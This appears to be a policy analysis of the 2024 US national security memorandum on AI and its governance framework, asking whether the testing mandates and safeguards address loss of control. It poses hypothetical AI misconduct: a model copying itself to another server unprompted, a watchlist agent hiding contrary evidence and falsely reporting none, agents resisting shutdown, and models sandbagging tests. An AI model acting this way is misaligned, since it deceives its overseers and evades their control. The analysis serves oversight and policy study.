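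Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University on the day it was published. His speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), gave most attention to the danger of wasting America's lead. Sullivan warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage to competitors that deployed theirs faster. He also spoke of a risk of "strategic surprise". On the White House press call the evening before, an official had described this worry as a surprise "by our rivals, such as China", though the phrase could in principle include a surprise from AI itself.

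Sullivan did not raise loss of control when he discussed how quickly AI might advance, though the subject would have fit there. He said experts disagreed widely, with some expecting AI capabilities to grow exponentially within the decade, "building on themselves", and others expecting a plateau. He said the government had to be ready for every possibility in between. He presented the fast scenario as a huge technological shift, without suggesting that people might be unable to direct the systems they had built. In practice, he concluded, the government would update its rules regularly.

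Sullivan called for safety standards that would show how AI systems "might fail in the real world" and for tests before public release. He argued mainly that safety would speed up adoption, because officials are slow to use systems they lack confidence in. He compared this to the early railroads, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. The argument works well for accidents and misuse, but less well for loss of control, where a worrying test result might be a reason not to deploy a system at all.

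None of this shows that Sullivan dismissed the danger. In an interview after leaving office, which 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* republished, he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four categories: security, economics, society and existential. "Existential" is one of the words missing from NSM-25. The interview can't establish what Sullivan thought in October 2024, but it makes it harder to argue that the people behind the memorandum were unfamiliar with the idea of existential risk.

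The case for the broader interpretation rests almost entirely on the text: harm "without malicious intent", "unintended behavior", the borrowed definition, and the order to prioritize safety research. These passages show that an agency could have worked on misalignment under NSM-25 without exceeding its instructions, but not that the White House wanted it to. An interpretation centered on misuse and competition explains the memorandum's purpose much better, and it matches both Sullivan's speech and nearly all the outside analysis.

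IST was the main exception among the commentators, as it looked at the test list instead of the definitions. It connected one item on the list, "system autonomy", to its own concern about leaving the human out of the loop, and said the subject needed further research.

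## What the AI Safety Institute was told to test, October 2024

In section 3.3 of NSM-25, the White House told AISI to build a lasting capability to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" of frontier models. AISI was to assess risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, along with "other risks as appropriate". The term "system autonomy" appears nowhere else in the memorandum. Where appropriate, AISI also had to consider human rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and free expression.

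A senior Biden administration official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, said in the podcast interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025) that Executive Order 14110 led to AISI's creation but did not directly mention it. Section 3.3 of the memorandum is therefore the clearest public record of which dangers the president wanted AISI to look for in new models.

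### Who had to test what

The White House divided the testing by secrecy and expertise. AISI was to lead the unclassified tests, except those on nuclear risks, and agencies with the relevant secrets were to run the classified ones. The memorandum sets its deadlines in days from signing, so the dates below are calculated from the signing date.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines |
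|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA able to test by 21 February 2025; AISI's first tests by 22 April 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI, consulting Defense and others | AISI's first tests by 22 April 2025; plan for classified tests by 22 May 2025; Energy's pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
| System autonomy | AISI | No agency named | AISI's first tests of related abilities by 22 April 2025 |
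| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy | Energy | Ability to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April 2025; report to the president by 21 July 2025 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | AISI, as appropriate | No agency named | None |

AISI also had until 22 April 2025 to issue guidance for developers and recommend benchmarks, and until 21 July 2025 to send the president its first annual report. All these dates fell after Biden left office. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned at the time that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration.

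The orders for classified tests mostly concern misuse. The NSA had to test how much AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations, and the classified chemical and biological tests covered "deliberate" threats. The Energy Department's order has no similar wording. The department had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve their performance, which would show what a determined user could make them do.

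Caleb Withers of CNAS explained that some tests had to be secret because governments hold specialized data that could make a model much more capable, and because unclassified tests can reveal only a limited amount about a risk such as nuclear proliferation. But another country might mistake secret research on AI-designed pathogens for a weapons program, so the plan for chemical and biological tests had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding.

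Among the security risks that AISI had to assess, only system autonomy lacks a classified counterpart in the public text, perhaps because checking whether a program can copy itself requires no secrets, unlike checking whether a bomb design would work. This also left AISI with no obvious partner on autonomy. It could turn to the NSA about hacking and to the national laboratories about weapons, but no agency had decades of experience with AI systems that evade their operators.

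The memorandum also covers some risks in much more detail than others. Chemical and biological risks have their own subsection, with tasks that range from screening orders for synthetic DNA to guidance on computer-based research, due on 17 April 2026, while system autonomy is covered in two words.

AISI was poorly equipped to develop a new field of testing alone. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight deliverables that it was fully or partly responsible for, and thought it lacked the funding and staff to meet them. He also found it unclear how its role related to that of the expert agencies. However, the memorandum required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

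Official summaries of the work soon left autonomy out. Five days after Biden signed the memorandum, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, listed AISI's new tasks on a slide in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024). The slide names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only where it describes work shared with other agencies. It doesn't say what AISI's own tests would cover. In November, AISI set up a task force to coordinate testing across agencies. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists the same kinds of risk, adds critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and ends the list with "and more". Because both lists describe shared work, neither shows that AISI had dropped a subject it was handling alone.

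### What "system autonomy" could mean

Neither NSM-25 nor Executive Order 14110 defines system autonomy. Engineers generally use "autonomy" for how much a system can do without step-by-step instructions. A network agent that installs a month of updates unaided is more autonomous than one that asks permission for each. Customers want that ability, so the risk must come from what else it makes possible. A criminal might need less skill if an agent can carry out a whole break-in, or operators might be unable to stop an agent that can run without them.

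The closest comparison is Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In April 2024 it tested models in four areas, which its *Fourth progress report* lists as "Cyber, Chem-Bio, Safeguards and Autonomous Systems". Apart from safeguards, this is nearly the same as the US institute's list. A later page about the British institute's research describes autonomy as the ability of AI systems to conduct their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade control, which are the capabilities a system would need to escape its operators. The American drafters may have borrowed the category, since the two institutes were already working together, but the memorandum does not adopt a British definition.

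Knight said that in its early mandate, AISI focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and "AI R&D", meaning how models could help develop other models in ways that might be harmful. This list has AI research where the memorandum has system autonomy. If AISI interpreted system autonomy this way, it covered only part of what the British institute meant by the term and left out evading control. However, Knight was giving a short answer in an interview and was not commenting on the wording of NSM-25.

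Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary for clients, listed autonomy among the risks without explaining it. Parrish and colleagues also repeated the term without comment. The R Street Institute discussed AISI's duties under the heading of foreign interference and cyber threats and did not mention autonomy.

### The order to test two models

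Section 3.3(e) turns the general list into a specific task. By 22 April 2025, AISI had to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, "subject to private sector cooperation". Strictly speaking, AISI would have complied if it had asked every company and they had all refused. The tests had to assess whether the models could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
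- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- build and launch further models able to do these things, or in the memorandum's words "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities";
- pose any other risks that AISI identified.

A model that aids a cyberattack or accelerates weapons development is helping a person, while one that carries out malicious behavior autonomously does the harm itself. In the autonomous case, it is unclear whose malice the word "malicious" refers to.

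"Malicious" could refer to the user's intent. For example, a thief might tell an agent to empty a company's bank account, and the agent might find a weak password, log in and move the money without further help. People already call password-stealing software malicious because its author meant harm, even though the software has no wishes. The memorandum's seven other uses of "malicious" support this interpretation, since each describes people, their intentions or their use of AI.

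But "malicious behavior" could also describe a kind of act, regardless of who started it. Deleting backups would then count whether an employee with a grudge ordered it or an agent did it to avoid a restart. This is the most practical reading for testers, who can observe a model's actions more easily than anyone's motives. Under this reading, the order covers a model even when no user is malicious, if the model's actions look like an attack.

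The phrase fits poorly when a model's conduct is unwanted but not hostile. The network agent that puts off security updates and records them as complete is misaligned, but few people would call it malicious. A tester who took "malicious" literally could see the agent falsify records and not report it under that heading.

The order is about capabilities, so AISI could have run its tests without deciding whether to worry about malicious users or malicious models. A model that can break into a server when asked is also able to do so unasked. The order does not require AISI to test the model's propensity to act unasked. The phrase is therefore compatible with concern about loss of control, but one would also expect it from drafters who were worried only about criminals with more capable tools.

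The words about automating the development and deployment of other models are a somewhat better sign of concern about loss of control, because they do not mention malice and they describe a process that could escape human oversight without anyone intending it. If AI systems design, train and launch their successors, people may understand each generation less well than the last. The word "deployment" matters because a model that can put other models into operation can do more than assist a researcher.

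The memorandum limits its concern about AI building other models to models "with such capabilities", meaning cyberattacks, weapons and malicious behavior. A criminal group that used one model to build a hundred hacking models would clearly fit this description. An AI system that built a successor nobody could control, but with no special ability to carry out attacks, would fit less clearly. The distinction might not matter much in practice, since building either kind of model would take the same programming and research skills.

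The final item on the list, other risks that AISI identified, let the institute test for risks the list didn't name. AISI could have decided that deception or resistance to shutdown was a risk and designed a test for it. It had staff who could have done this, including its head of safety, Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. But the decision to test would have been AISI's own, and a later director could have reversed it.

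Another problem with such tests is that a model may recognize them and perform differently than it would in real use, which Knight discussed as "sandbagging". This could hide a dangerous skill in a test of misuse, and in a test of loss of control, the attempt to fool the testers would itself be part of the danger. The memorandum comes closest to addressing this problem by requiring AISI's annual report to assess whether its testing tools were adequate.

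AISI also had to recommend ways to measure general abilities in science, mathematics, programming and reasoning. Withers welcomed this because frontier models in 2024 struggled to stay "on track" over long tasks, and improvement there could transform autonomous hacking, weapons research and military technology. A model would also need to stay on track to evade its operators for long, a possibility Withers did not raise.

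Testing just before release suits misuse better than loss of control. Members of the public cannot misuse a model until they have access to it, but the company may already be running it on its own computers before the tests, and an escape could begin there. AISI could have asked for earlier access, but the company would have decided whether to grant it.

### Guidance for companies and research by agencies

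The two-model tests would cover only companies that cooperated, while AISI's guidance was for every developer, so its contents potentially mattered more. The memorandum lists five topics the guidance had to cover. One is how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons or automated cyberattacks. Another is societal risk, such as harassment and impersonation, and a third is how to prevent "malicious or improper use". The other two, testing whether safeguards work and managing risk from early development through release, could apply to any danger.

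AISI had to assess system autonomy but did not have to include it in its guidance to companies on testing, although the list of topics was open and AISI could have added it. The guidance also had to build on earlier work under the executive order. In July 2024 NIST had released a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In an interview for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, described it as guidance on preventing deliberate misuse, and gave faked events, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons as examples. AISI published a second draft in January 2025.

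The research clause, section 3.3(h), focuses less on people with bad intentions. Its optional topics include interpretability, described earlier, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. On the network, engineers might prove that the software relaying the agent's commands can never let the agent change an administrator's password. The proof would hold whether an intruder, a faulty log or the agent's own training prompted the attempt. Proving something similar about the agent's aims would be far harder, because nobody knows how to write "does what the operators want" as a precise specification.

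Another part of the clause calls for research on the "security, robustness, and reliability of AI systems and controls". That could include better ways to shut a system down, though the next instructions are about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. AISI had already planned some relevant research before the memorandum. Kelly's June 2024 slides, in *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), list interpretability as a research topic, but they say the "initial focus" of testing is capabilities that could threaten national security.

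The memorandum is most specific about misuse. It set a deadline for AISI to tell companies how to measure a model's usefulness to weapon makers, but no deadline for research that might reveal a model's aims.

### Evaluations of the government's own AI

Section 3.3(d) made each agency, not AISI, responsible for evaluating AI it was considering for national security use. Agencies could also run their own tests on unreleased models when deciding what to buy.

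Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), had already made this division by exempting AI in national security systems from NIST's red-teaming guidelines. The division is reasonable because an intelligence agency knows what it wants a system to do and which secrets the system will handle, and a standards institute with a small staff could not vet every purchase. Intelligence officials also began to write their own rules. The law firm Hunton's summary, *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance on acquiring and using foundation models in late November 2024.

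Testing a model on its own can miss the danger of losing control, which depends heavily on what people allow a system to do. AISI might test a model on an isolated computer and find little to worry about. If a defense agency then used the same model to run a network, with authority over accounts and passwords, the model would have opportunities that AISI had not examined. Only the agency would be responsible for checking the complete system.

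NSM-25 let each agency choose its own tests, within the framework's minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. These safeguards had to include sufficient testing, human oversight and continuing monitoring, but the memorandum did not require agencies to test for system autonomy. Agencies could ask AISI for advice and had to share their safety results with it where secrecy rules allowed. Parrish and colleagues reported the American Civil Liberties Union's complaint that national security agencies were "left to police themselves". The ACLU was concerned about transparency and civil liberties, but its objection applies equally to loss of control.

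### A model that copies itself

Suppose a company gives AISI access to an unreleased model. The testers place it on an isolated network, with its weights stored on one of the servers, and ask it to repair a fault. The model repairs the fault, then copies itself to a second server and runs the copy, though nobody told it to. None of the people involved wants to cause harm.

"System autonomy" in section 3.3(c) is the best match. The model acted without instructions in a way that could make it harder to shut down, and the term is broad enough to include that. But the term only names a kind of risk, so AISI would have to decide for itself whether the copy was a serious finding or a curiosity.

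The more detailed order in section 3.3(e) matches the incident less closely. The model acted autonomously, but copying a file is not obviously malicious. Stealing a password to get into the second server would have been more clearly malicious. The model also deployed a model, though arguably not an "other" model, since the copy was identical. The testers could report the incident as a cyber capability, because malicious software often needs to spread between computers. They could also report it under the provision for other risks, which would certainly cover it if AISI chose to apply that provision.

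The executive order's reporting rule mentioned self-replication, and it would have applied if the company had seen the same thing in its own red-team tests. NSM-25 did not repeat the term.

Before the model's release, AISI would have to share its findings and any appropriate remedies with the president's national security adviser, other agencies as appropriate, and the developer. It would also summarize the findings in its next annual report to the president, and state whether it thought a fix was necessary and whether any fix had worked. Section 3.3 did not require AISI to tell Congress or the public.

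If AISI decided that the model could be used to seriously harm the public, it would also pass on the government's recommendations to the company. This provision seems to be about human users, but an official could probably interpret it broadly enough to cover a model acting unprompted.

The memorandum left agencies' existing legal powers intact but gave them no new ones over developers. AISI could recommend that a company delay releasing a model, retrain it or restrict its access to other computers, but the company could decline and release the model the next day. The government's main leverage would be as a customer, since an agency could refuse to buy the model until the company fixed it. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence also had to develop procedures for sharing information when a contractor's AI system showed safety risks, so a warning might reach other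 buyers.

If the incident had happened while an intelligence agency was testing the model for its own use, the agency would have been in charge. It could have refused to deploy the system, and it would have had to give AISI its safety test results within 30 days, unless secrecy rules barred sharing them.

The same reporting route would apply if a tester had ordered the model to copy itself. That is reasonable for someone worried about criminals, because the capability is the same. But someone worried about loss of control would most need to know that the model acted without an instruction, and no clause in section 3.3 required AISI to record that.

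### The debate over voluntary testing

Because participation was voluntary, the companies most in need of testing could stay out of it. A developer that had cut corners, or that suspected its model would do badly, had the most to lose by letting AISI test it. Developers that took part could still ignore the results. The Congressional Research Service later warned that a 2026 executive order, which also relied on voluntary participation, could leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined. It added that reviews might be too short to identify potential risks.

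Kelly had answered the objection in the CSIS interview, three months before Biden signed NSM-25. Kelly said companies had "a real incentive to get this right", since a serious failure could hold back the whole industry. Kelly added that they were eager for expertise that only the government had, such as the intelligence agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks, and said all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with AISI on testing. By October AISI had formal agreements with two, OpenAI and Anthropic. The trade publication MeriTalk cited the agreements as a sign that AISI was "ahead of the curve".

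Kelly also thought AISI could adapt faster because it was not a regulator. Its voluntary guidance could still pressure developers through their customers. Gregory Allen, who interviewed her, gave the example of a bank's technology chief asking a supplier whether it followed AISI's recommendations, and Kelly agreed.

Another defense is that the science was still unsettled. Kelly said in December 2024 that developers themselves were struggling to prevent abuse of their systems, which left governments with no easy fix, according to Reuters' *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (2024). Knight favored encouraging a lot of safety testing but opposed requiring any specific test or score, arguing that tests were still unreliable and that a universal one would block innovation without necessarily making anyone safer. Knight also pointed out that safety depends on who uses a model and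 how, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether it is safe.

Knight's argument is good against a legal pass mark but weaker against compulsory access, because Congress could require companies to let AISI examine their models without setting a score the models must reach. Poor tests would even be a reason for more access, since researchers need models to practice on.

The argument from incentives works best for failures that would embarrass a company and drive away its customers. It works less well for a rare disaster, such as loss of control, that would mostly harm other people, especially if a company fears that a rival will release its model first. However, testing what a model does when its instructions conflict with its survival could require weeks of help from the developer's engineers, and a company might provide more help voluntarily than under a court order.

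In October 2024, the executive order supplemented the voluntary tests by requiring developers of the largest models to report their own test results. This requirement was incomplete, as Kelly had said in July that the Commerce Department's detailed rules were not yet final. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, calling it overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. The first deadline in section 3.3 was then still a month away.

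## Prohibited and high-impact uses in the framework, October 2024

NSM-25 made each agency responsible for testing the AI it used for national security. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set the rules for that use. It banned some uses outright and required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses and for AI that affected the careers of federal staff. For all other uses, the White House only encouraged agencies to apply the safeguards.

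### Sixteen kinds of use

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, safety, rights or certain other interests. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The framework also listed seven activities in which agencies had to presume AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The table below groups these activities and the nine prohibited uses by the kind of harm involved.

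| Harm | Prohibited | Presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and discrimination | Profiling or tracking people solely for exercising their rights; unlawfully suppressing free speech or access to a lawyer; unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion or similar traits; inferring emotions from personal data, with exceptions; inferring traits such as religion or politics from biometrics alone | Identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action; classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat; uses on an existing White House budget office list, if they occur in the United States, affect US persons or concern immigration |
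| Official judgments left to a machine | Making the final decision on someone's immigration status; issuing intelligence based solely on AI without a sufficient warning | Determining immigration status; using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence |
| Death and destruction | Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight; removing the human from nuclear decisions | Work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons; malicious software that acts without human oversight |

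Immigration and intelligence appear in both the prohibited and high-impact categories because the rules depended on how much officials left to AI. AI could help decide an asylum claim, with safeguards, but an official had to make the final decision. An agency could even issue an intelligence report based solely on AI if it warned readers clearly enough.

Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of the nine prohibited things, so the bans depend on what officials intend. Suppose an agency trains a model to find employees who might leak secrets, and the model learns to flag people who attend protests. The agency is now tracking people for exercising their rights, but no official intended it, so the ban on such tracking does not clearly apply. A more general sentence just before the list might cover this case, since it prohibits any use that breaks the law or poses "unacceptable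 levels of risk", whatever the intent.

The bans do not mention AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. This omission makes sense because an agency can order its staff not to track protesters, but orders may have no effect on a misaligned AI system. Rules about loss of control would fit more naturally among the safeguards.

Department heads had to add categories to the prohibited and high-impact lists "as needed" and publish the additions, with classified annexes where appropriate. An agency could therefore have classed any AI agent with control over passwords as high-impact.

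The framework did not apply at every stage, however. A footnote excludes most research, products that an agency is only considering buying, and the controlled tests that the framework requires. The tests needed an exemption because an agency can't finish them before it starts them, but if a model escaped from a test network, most of the safeguards would not yet be in effect.

### The human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons

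The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The framework does not define "in the loop," but the term usually means that a process cannot continue until a person acts. The word "informing" extends the ban beyond the launch order, presumably to the work of officers who interpret warning data and tell the president whether an attack is real. AI could still help those officers as long as they stayed involved.

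The rule's wording comes almost entirely from the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of US nuclear policy, where it ends a passage on preventing "unintended nuclear escalation" through accidental or unauthorized use of a weapon. The passage also describes other precautions, such as keeping land-based missiles off "hair trigger" alert and using reliable sensors to give the president time to think. It does not mention AI. The rule began as a protection against false alarms and unauthorized launches, and the White House later applied it to AI.

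The 2022 version is stronger in one respect, because the department promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", while the 2024 ban depends on intent. For example, officers might rely on AI summaries of warning data until nobody checked the original signals. This passive loss of control would break the 2022 promise more clearly than the 2024 ban, since nobody had intended to remove the human.

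The United States also tried to persuade other countries to adopt the rule. In February 2023, the State Department proposed a declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. The draft called for "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to nuclear decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The version that countries endorsed that November left this wording out, and CNAS (2024) urged the United States to keep seeking agreement on it. Fortune (2024) reported that a non-binding document from a September 2024 summit in Seoul included similar wording, and that China did not sign it.

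On 16 November 2024, three weeks after the framework came out, Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) pointed out that China had never said this before. The statement is narrower than the framework's ban because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. The readout mentions no means of checking compliance.

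Sullivan told reporters that neither government had feared that AI would soon be given control of nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him calling human control "a good place to start" for two nuclear powers that led the world in AI. The statement was therefore more a precaution and a diplomatic opening than a response to a known danger.

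In December 2024 Congress put a related principle into the annual defense act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including how weapons function, how crews verify that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Like the Lima statement, it does not mention human involvement in informing the president. Because the section is part of a statute, it did not depend on the framework.

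The nuclear ban is a binding rule against a danger that can arise without anyone intending harm. If a warning system broke down, was hacked or began to pursue an aim of its own, a human could still refuse to act, but only if they noticed something was wrong. A system that chose which sensor readings an officer saw could mislead the officer without removing any human from the loop. Nothing in the ban's history suggests that its drafters had this in mind. They were limiting how much authority people could give machines and did not address whether a machine might try to take more.

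### Malicious software that spreads by itself

Among the high-impact uses, the closest to loss of control is the use of malicious software "designed to allow AI" to do any of the following automatically, with nobody overseeing it:

- produce or alter code, with a risk of "unintended performance or operation";
- spread on its own;
- physically damage or disrupt critical infrastructure.

The malicious software would be the government's own. An agency might use it to break into a hostile state's network, for example. "Malicious" describes what the software does to the computers it infects, and the officials who launch it may be acting lawfully.

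Such a tool could escape its operators' control. If it rewrote its own code and kept spreading, it might reach a hospital or an ally's power grid, and the agency might have no way to recall it. This could happen even if the officials intended no harm beyond the original target. The framework evidently accounts for this danger, since it mentions missing oversight, autonomous spread and unintended operation in the same sentence.

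However, the clause covers only malicious software "designed to" have this freedom, so it omits systems that become hard to control because of aims their developers did not want. The network agent described earlier might copy itself to new servers to avoid a restart, but it is not malicious software, and nobody designed it to spread. An official could still classify it as high-impact under the general definition, but only by recognizing the risk in advance.

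Agencies could use this software if they followed the safeguards, but they could not use AI to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would probably have put the stricter limits on the software. The bans mostly protect individuals from the state, and the administration may not have wanted to give up a cyber weapon that rivals could build.

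Some of the safeguards also fit the software badly. An agency had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of the AI's actions, yet this software was on the list because it acts without oversight. An agency might comply by having a senior official approve each launch. Regular monitoring would be harder, because the software would be running on somebody else's computers.

### Minimum safeguards and waivers

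Agencies had to start following the minimum practices by 22 April 2025, 180 days after publication. There were twelve, and these are the most relevant to loss of control:

- Before using the AI, the agency assessed its purpose, benefits, data and possible ways of failing. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.
- The agency tested the AI in a realistic setting to confirm that it would work as intended.
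- "To the extent practicable", somebody not directly involved in developing the system evaluated it for its planned use.
- People oversaw the AI's decisions or actions as appropriate, with clear responsibility for them and a way to refer cases to senior leaders.
- After deployment, the agency regularly monitored and tested the AI, and staff periodically reviewed whether its risks had changed.

Other practices covered discrimination, overreliance, operator training, and ways for staff to report unsafe or anomalous uses. Agencies also had to consider the nine risks in section 4.2(c) of NSM-25 and address any others specific to their work.

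These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they address loss of control less fully because none explicitly requires an agency to check that it can shut a system down. An agency that identified this risk could have added such a check, but the framework did not prompt agencies to look for the risk.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver any number of times. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would gravely damage national security. For example, a test for racial bias might increase privacy risks if it required an agency to collect data on people's race.

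A chief AI officer who granted a waiver had to consult other officials, such as those responsible for civil liberties, and tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year. Liang noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024) that agencies could not get waivers for prohibited uses, so a chief AI officer could not waive the nuclear ban, though they could waive safeguards on self-spreading software.

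The chief AI officer was also responsible for removing barriers to AI use and could serve as the independent evaluator, so the same official might promote a system, evaluate it and then excuse it from a safeguard. The framework allowed an agency to choose a different evaluator but did not require it.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The framework's only sentence on autonomous weapons leaves them to Defense Department Directive 3000.09 and related policies. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, and the law professor Chris Jenks explained in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the directive required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The framework, by contrast, required agencies to begin its safeguards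 before using high-impact AI, but not before developing it.

The directive regulated autonomous weapons without banning them. On the White House press call, a reporter asked whether the United States might join a UN effort to ban lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Officials pointed to the directive and the declaration but did not commit to a ban. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive in June 2026.

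The framework required military uses of AI to follow the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), although the declaration was not legally binding on the countries that endorsed it. One of its measures, as reproduced by AGORA, calls for safeguards against failures, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show "unintended behavior". This is the closest the framework comes to requiring an off switch, and it applies even if nobody intends harm.

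Steene and Jenks wrote that the measure applies to all military AI, including systems that are not weapons, and that more serious consequences call for stronger safeguards. Their example was a space rocket's automatic self-destruct system, which can react faster than a person. Unlike a rocket that veers off course, a misaligned AI agent might try to disable its off switch. A switch that works on faulty systems could therefore meet the declaration's standard and still fail on an agent that resists being shut down.

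### An agent that conceals an error

Suppose a civilian intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search travel and phone records and recommend names for a terrorist watchlist. The agent confuses two men with the same name and recommends the wrong one. It later finds a passport record that reveals the mistake. Its training rewarded recommendations that analysts never reversed, so it leaves the record out of the case file and reports that it found no conflicting evidence.

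The agency, not AISI, would be responsible for testing this agent. The agency would also have to presume that the agent was high-impact, because the list of high-impact uses includes classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. All twelve practices would then apply unless the chief AI officer had waived some.

The risk assessment might help if its writers thought of the problem. They had to document possible failure modes and how the agency would measure the AI's errors. A false report about the evidence is easier to overlook than a mistaken identity. If the agency counted errors using the agent's own reports, it would miss the errors that the agent concealed.

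Realistic testing could catch the agent if testers planted contradictory records and checked whether the records reached the case file. Testers who scored only the final recommendations might miss the concealment, especially if most recommendations were right. An independent evaluator might be more willing to search the original records, though the agency could decide that independent evaluation was not practicable.

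Human oversight may be the weakest protection here, although it looks like the strongest. An analyst reads the file that the agent prepared on each name and approves the name because the file is consistent. Training against overreliance might persuade the analyst to check the passport database too, but few people would do that for hundreds of cases a week.

After deployment, regular monitoring would offer the best chance of finding files that lacked contrary evidence. Auditors would eventually find some if they drew a random sample of cases and rebuilt each file from the original records. The agency had to monitor the AI's operation and risks, but it could also comply by tracking how often analysts reversed a recommendation, and the agent would look excellent by that measure.

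None of the practices mentions deception. If auditors found the missing passport record, they might conclude that the search tool had failed and fix the way it matched names. That would prevent some future errors, but the agent would still have a reason to hide the others. To discover that the agent had hidden the record, the auditors would have to ask whether it had seen the record, and the framework contains no instruction to do so.

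The procedures for reporting an incident are also written as if a person were at fault. They mostly concern "misuse", which oversight officials were to investigate and report to agency leaders. The framework suggests that they also document "AI incidents", which would cover the watchlist case, but it does not define the term. Employees could also report concerns that AI was improperly harming civil liberties, privacy or safety, but the man on the watchlist would have no reason to suspect that an AI agent was involved.

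The safeguards might not apply to a similar agent in a less sensitive role. If an agency considered the network agent's work routine maintenance, the framework would not require anyone to assess or test the agent, even if it falsified its records in the same way.

### Civil liberties criticism and the case for flexibility

Civil liberties groups had been asking for rules like these. In March 2024 the budget office issued protections for most federal uses of AI, but the ACLU objected that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement seriously weakened them. Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, had earlier argued that intelligence and border agencies should provide equivalent protections "wherever possible", with some room to adjust them (he gave surveillance and watchlists as examples). Several months before the framework appeared, a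 group of organizations complained in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), a legal policy institute, that the public knew little about the AI already in use.

The framework met part of this demand, but Toomey and the Brennan Center's Faiza Patel thought it did so weakly. In their comments for Just Security, both criticized the word "solely" in the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights, because an agency can usually name some additional reason for its interest in a person. Patel also noted that outsiders could not tell which programs came under the framework and which under the budget office's rules, so they could not be sure which protections applied.

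Civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in their annual reports, but in Patel's experience such reports often contained little detail. Patel doubted that internal offices could restrain their own agencies, writing that those at the Department of Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop abuses, including racial and religious profiling.

Toomey mainly complained that agencies would continue to police themselves. Neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an existing body that Patel thought could provide outside review. Toomey also objected that people harmed by an AI system would get no notice and have little recourse. The framework did provide for notice and a human appeal, where practicable, when AI affected someone's federal job, so a government employee denied a promotion could have more protection than a traveler wrongly placed on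 a watchlist.

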